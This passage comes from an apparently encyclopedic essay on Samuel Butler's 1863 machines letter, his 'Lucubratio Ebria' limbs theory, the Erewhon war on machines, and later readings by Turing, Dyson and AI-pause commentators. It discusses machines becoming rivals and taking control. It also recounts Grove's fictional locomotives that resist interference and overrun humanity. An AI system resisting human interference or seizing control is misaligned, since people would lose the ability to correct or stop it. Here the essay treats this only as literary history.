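The proportions of the letter favour Mumford's view, since Butler argues for the forecast at length, with examples and a footnote, and doesn't argue for the war at all. But much of the forecast is as comic as the war, and in 1872 Butler called the whole theory absurd. He may have been playing it down for Darwin's benefit, but the remark still counts heavily against Mumford's view. A more cautious version is that Butler took some steps of the forecast seriously, especially people's growing dependence on machines, without believing they would lead to the "glorious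 creatures".

The sentence about slavery is also hard to place on either side of Mumford's line. It belongs to the call for war, but it is also Butler's last argument for the forecast. That argument works only on readers who have already refused to fight, as Butler could count on every reader of the Press to do.

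## What did Butler and later readers make of the argument?

Butler kept rewriting the machines letter until 1872 and wrote a reply to it during that time. He recalled the order of the pieces in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, which Standard Ebooks reproduces. The letter came first, and "shortly after" it the Press printed a second article about machines from a different point of view. In 1865 he enlarged the letter as "The Mechanical Creation", which G. J. Holyoake's London paper, the Reasoner, published on 1 July. He then enlarged it again into the Book of the Machines.

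By 1870 Butler had also written a few satirical pieces on other subjects, and a friend, F. N. Broome, suggested combining everything into a book. Butler was trying to make his name as a painter and worked on the manuscript only on Sundays. Chapman & Hall turned it down in 1871, after their reader reported that it was a philosophical work unlikely to be popular. Trübner published it at the end of March 1872, and the first edition sold out in about three weeks.

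The identity of the second article is uncertain. Butler had no copy of it, but he says it was the basis of the last part of Chapter 25 of *Erewhon*, where a character argues that machines are extra limbs. The Press printed Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria", which has that argument and many of the same phrases, but not until 29 July 1865, more than two years after the letter. Primrose (1960), in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, asked the Press whether anyone had searched its files for the missing article. The newspaper replied that on 15 September 1863 it had printed a long letter headed "From Our Mad Correspondent". Professor Joseph Jones (not the Festing Jones who edited the *Note-Books*) had recently found a "strong likelihood" that Butler wrote it.

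The date of "From Our Mad Correspondent" is about right, and it may also have been one of the two squibs that Emma Darwin credited to the author of the dialogue. But nobody has proved that Butler wrote it, and "Lucubratio Ebria" fits his description of the contents. Butler probably misremembered the date. "Lucubratio Ebria" came out four weeks after "The Mechanical Creation", so when he wrote of "a few days or weeks" in 1880, he may have been thinking of that gap.

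Butler described "The Mechanical Creation", which added a disclaimer about ridiculing Darwin, as a longer version of the letter rather than a change of mind. Yet he must have written "Lucubratio Ebria", which argues against that article's view of machines as rivals, at about the same time. It mentions "the late Mr. Cobden", so he wrote it after the politician Richard Cobden died on 2 April 1865. He sent it from England, and the post took about two months, so it was probably already on its way to Christchurch when the Reasoner published "The Mechanical Creation".

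### Machines as limbs

"Lucubratio Ebria" means something like "a drunken night's work". Butler begins by admitting to a single glass of hot whisky and water in the small hours. He warns that what follows is part truth and part dream, and that readers must work out which is which.

Butler starts with animals, which have never altered their own limbs on purpose. Chance and the deaths of the weak shaped those limbs over millions of years. Then an ape picked up a stick, and Butler supposes that its descendants came to walk upright through carrying sticks, used them to beat their younger brothers, and eventually found that a stick was also a lever. He had described the lever in the 1863 letter as the ancestor of the whole mechanical kingdom, but in this later account he treats it as one of the first limbs that a creature added to itself by forethought, which made man "a vertebrate machinate mammal",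 a mammal equipped with machines.

The mind grew along with the body, because a hand that could handle more things gave its owner more to think about. Butler suggests that elephants owe their intelligence to their trunks, whereas an opossum's tail can grip things but is too far from its eyes to have the same effect. Bees have a high civilisation but lack good hands and have never made themselves extra limbs, so they seem to stay the same from century to century. People would be almost as fixed as bees, he argues, if their inventions did not keep changing what their bodies can do.

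As evidence, Butler says that Chinese civilisation had come to a halt because the Chinese had stopped inventing limbs, and he calls the way of life of "savage tribes" with few implements scarcely human. These claims are prejudiced, and they are also bad evidence. Butler lists the printing press among the inventions that made his readers what they were, but the Chinese had printed books for centuries before Europeans did.

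Butler concludes that every invention is an addition to the human body, and that it is "a mistake" to agree with "a previous correspondent of this paper" (himself, writing as Cellarius) that machines are separate beings that will triumph over people. He describes a train as a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once, and an umbrella as an organ for keeping off the rain. He also counts a man's pocket-book as part of his memory, and spectacles, false teeth and a wig as parts he gains with age. He says people inherit these limbs by being born into a society that already has them, which makes us "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship".

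Butler reasons that if machines are limbs, rich people have more limbs than poor people. He goes on to say that the main varieties of humankind are now the rich and the poor, that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has ever seen, and that people revere the rich much as a dog reveres its master. He then qualifies this slightly, explaining that a man with a thousand horse-power is more highly organised than a man with one, but not necessarily better.

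In the 1863 letter, Butler called the men who tended machines the machines' slaves. His 1865 joke about the rich corrects this. Its best-developed specimen of humanity has a carriage, two horses and a coachman, so one person can count as another's limb. On this view, a stoker would be a limb of whoever owned the engine, which describes his position better than calling him the engine's slave.

In "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler contradicts Cellarius but does not answer his best argument, which concerns self-acting power. Umbrellas, knives and spectacles are easy to call limbs because they do nothing unless somebody uses them. An engine that regulates itself is harder to call a limb, and Butler does not discuss that case.

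In 1901 Butler wrote that the limbs theory had led him to *Life and Habit* (1877), his first book on evolution. According to Neill's *The Machinate Literary Animal* (2014), Butler argued in that book that habits begin as acts of will and that descendants repeat them as unconscious memories. He presumably reasoned that if tools are limbs that people made on purpose, then limbs may be tools that our ancestors made on purpose and have forgotten making. In 1865, however, he had begun by denying that animals had any control over the shape of their limbs.

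### The war in fiction

In *Erewhon*, Butler gave the two theories to two imaginary authors and let the opponent of machines win. The result is the war he had called for in 1863. Machinists and anti-machinists fight for many years, and about half the population dies. The anti-machinists use every modern weapon and invent new ones, because the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insist on it. The anti-machine author had asked the country to destroy the last three hundred years' inventions and would have preferred five hundred. The country settles on 271 years, after several years of argument over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, which falls just inside the limit and is banned. When the narrator arrives centuries later, the surviving machines are in museums, and scholars study them as the English study flint arrowheads.

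The anti-machine author argues his case much more fully than Cellarius did. He tries to show that machines could become conscious, where Cellarius only asserted that they would gain something like intellect. Anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball of rock, he says, would have sworn that consciousness could never arise on it. He describes a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. If such behaviour is a low form of consciousness, a steam engine may have a little too. If it isn't, people are descended from things that had no consciousness, and the descendants of steam engines may also acquire it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks conscious machines are impossible, but it doesn't show that they are likely, because the same ball of rock also produced many things that never became conscious.

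Butler also takes up the objection that machines must always remain servants because people scrap any that fail to serve them. He replies that "they serve that they may rule". People compete with one another, and those with inferior machines fall behind and may even die. Machines can't fight for survival themselves, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". The machines' cunning is a figure of speech, but the real competition between people explains why they might keep building better machines even if they would all rather stop, since nobody can safely be the first to stop. This competition does not show that the machines are in charge, because the people who fall behind lose to other people.

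Butler changed his account of reproduction the most. In the letter he imagined steam engines one day developing reproductive organs. In the novel, Butler's author grants that nobody is ever likely to see two engines with "the young ones playing about the door of the shed". But red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, he says, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may likewise be part of the reproductive system of machines. He says it doesn't matter that no steam engine has built another, because a complicated machine is really "a city or society", and each of its parts has its own special breeders. Taylor and Dorin call this collective reproduction, and they find the idea again in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots do most of the work in the factory that makes robots.

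Comparing machines to clover, which relies on bees to reproduce, removes the letter's contradiction about whether machines will always need human help, because they could need it forever and still count as reproducing. But the comparison also makes machines less frightening, since bees and clover both benefit and neither rules the other.

The defender of machines repeats much of "Lucubratio Ebria", some of it word for word. He adds a fear that if machines make weak people as capable as strong ones, the weak will survive and pass on their weakness, until the whole body becomes a rudimentary organ and a person is "nothing but soul and mechanism". Taylor and Dorin present this fear as Butler's own, but in the novel it comes from the only writer who takes the machines' side.

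The defender of machines gets only a few pages and loses the argument, although his theory is the one Butler later developed. Neill thinks Butler doesn't base the satire on either theory. The anti-machine author believes that causes outside people's control determine everything they do, even whether a driver stops his train, which is hard to reconcile with urging them to change course. The defender admires a kind of progress that mostly benefits millionaires. On Neill's reading, Butler is ridiculing anyone who prefers a grand theory to common sense. The chapters Butler added in 1901 support this reading. In them, the Erewhonians give up meat on a prophet's advice, and then a philosopher argues that vegetables have rights too.

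### Rivals or limbs?

Much of Butler's evidence can't settle whether machines are our rivals or our limbs, because either way they would improve quickly, pass on their designs, and be things people depend on. Depending on something doesn't mean being enslaved by it, since we depend on our livers in order to live.

A more telling test would be what happens when a machine harms the people who use it. If they can give it up, it is behaving like a limb, but if it keeps multiplying when all of them would be better off without it, it looks more like a rival species, or at least a parasite. Weapons are a difficult case because they multiply against everyone's interest, as a parasite might, yet each one still does what its owner wants. Every country might gain if all of them disarmed, but each keeps its guns because its neighbours have guns.

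It would also matter whether machines could keep going without people. A severed arm soon dies, but machines that went on mining coal and building engines after people were gone would clearly be living for themselves. So would a machine that pursued an aim nobody had given it, but Butler knew of no machines of either kind.

On the evidence of the 1860s, the limbs theory is the better one. But it applies to machines as they are, and Butler warned about what they might become. A tool that needs less and less supervision could start as a limb and become a rival. The anti-machine author says that the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and the limbs theory does not rule this out.

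Philosophers have since taken ideas like the limbs theory seriously. Neill connects the theory with "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers ask whether a notebook can do for a man with Alzheimer's disease what memory does for other people. Butler had expressed the same idea in his joke about the pocket-book.

### Darwin, Turing and others

The Cambridge catalogue doesn't record when the copy of Butler's letter in Darwin's papers arrived, and some of it may not have been Darwin's. Darwin Online has a text of the letter under the same shelfmark, but it is a later reprint with an editor's note that cites *Life and Habit*. The reprint almost certainly comes from Festing Jones's 1912 edition, published thirty years after Darwin died, so somebody else must have added at least that part.

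Later writers often knew Butler's machines from *Erewhon*. Butler thought George Eliot had "cribbed" the novel for "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879), in which a narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves without being conscious, while people grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". *Babbage Meets Darwin* defends her, pointing out that she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew the science well enough to reach these ideas on her own. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. In his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a single Machine for everything, until the apparatus that repairs it breaks down. The Machine ruins people without wanting to rule them, which is close to the soundest part of Butler's argument.

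Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, also cited the novel, not the letter. At the end of a talk from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He must have meant the anti-machine author's prediction, because the machines lose in the country of Erewhon.

George Dyson made the letter better known by using its title for his 1997 book on the evolution of machine intelligence, and some readers know Butler mainly through him. One blogger, at Rough Type, knew the letter mainly from Dyson's quotations before finding the full text, and misdates it to 1865. Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, an entry on a history website, also cites Dyson. Osborne adds that Darwin "was offended", which is hard to reconcile with Butler's visit to the Darwins seven weeks after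 *Erewhon* came out.

The next writer Taylor and Dorin discuss after Butler is Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, though they searched mainly in English. In about 1867, Marshall described an imaginary learning machine to a Cambridge discussion club. The machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and those best at finding fuel would last longest. This is closer to Darwin's theory than anything in Butler's letter, because nobody chooses which machines survive. Taylor and Dorin also say that Butler thought humanity had already passed the point of no return. In the letter, he says this only of people who reply that destroying the machines is impossible.

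### The letter in 2025 and 2026

On 8 January 2025 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared the letter on social media and remarked that "the question of pausing or stopping AI is over 161 years old". The news sites TechSpot and IFLScience wrote about the post. Wildeford was referring to the letter's call for war on machines, but he didn't say that Butler almost certainly wasn't serious. The anti-machine author in *Erewhon* is a better precedent for a pause in AI development. He admits that existing machines are harmless and calls for a stop to "all further mechanical progress" because of what they may become, although he would also destroy three centuries of inventions. IFLScience wrote that the letter has "timely themes of artificial machines running amok", but Butler's machines are serene and treat people kindly.

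Danaylov (2025), in *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*, says Butler envisioned that machines would inevitably "replace humanity". Butler did call them our successors, but he expected people to live on as their domestic animals. Danaylov also shortens the passage about successors and cuts the words on self-acting power, which give Butler's main reason for thinking machines would become more than tools.

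Taylor (2026), in *When Victorian Locomotives Came to Life*, mentions Butler as one of the writers who had suggested that machines might reproduce and evolve, but leaves out the call for war and the theory of limbs. The article is about W. Grove, a nearly forgotten novelist who turned the idea into fiction. In *A Mexican Mystery* (1888), a locomotive that gathers its own fuel and water begins to resist anyone who interferes with it. In *The Wreck of a World* (1890), locomotives learn to build more of their kind, and later generations leave the rails and eventually cross the sea. Butler had predicted that machines would be kind to people because they would need people to feed them, but Grove's locomotives feed themselves, and human civilisation collapses.
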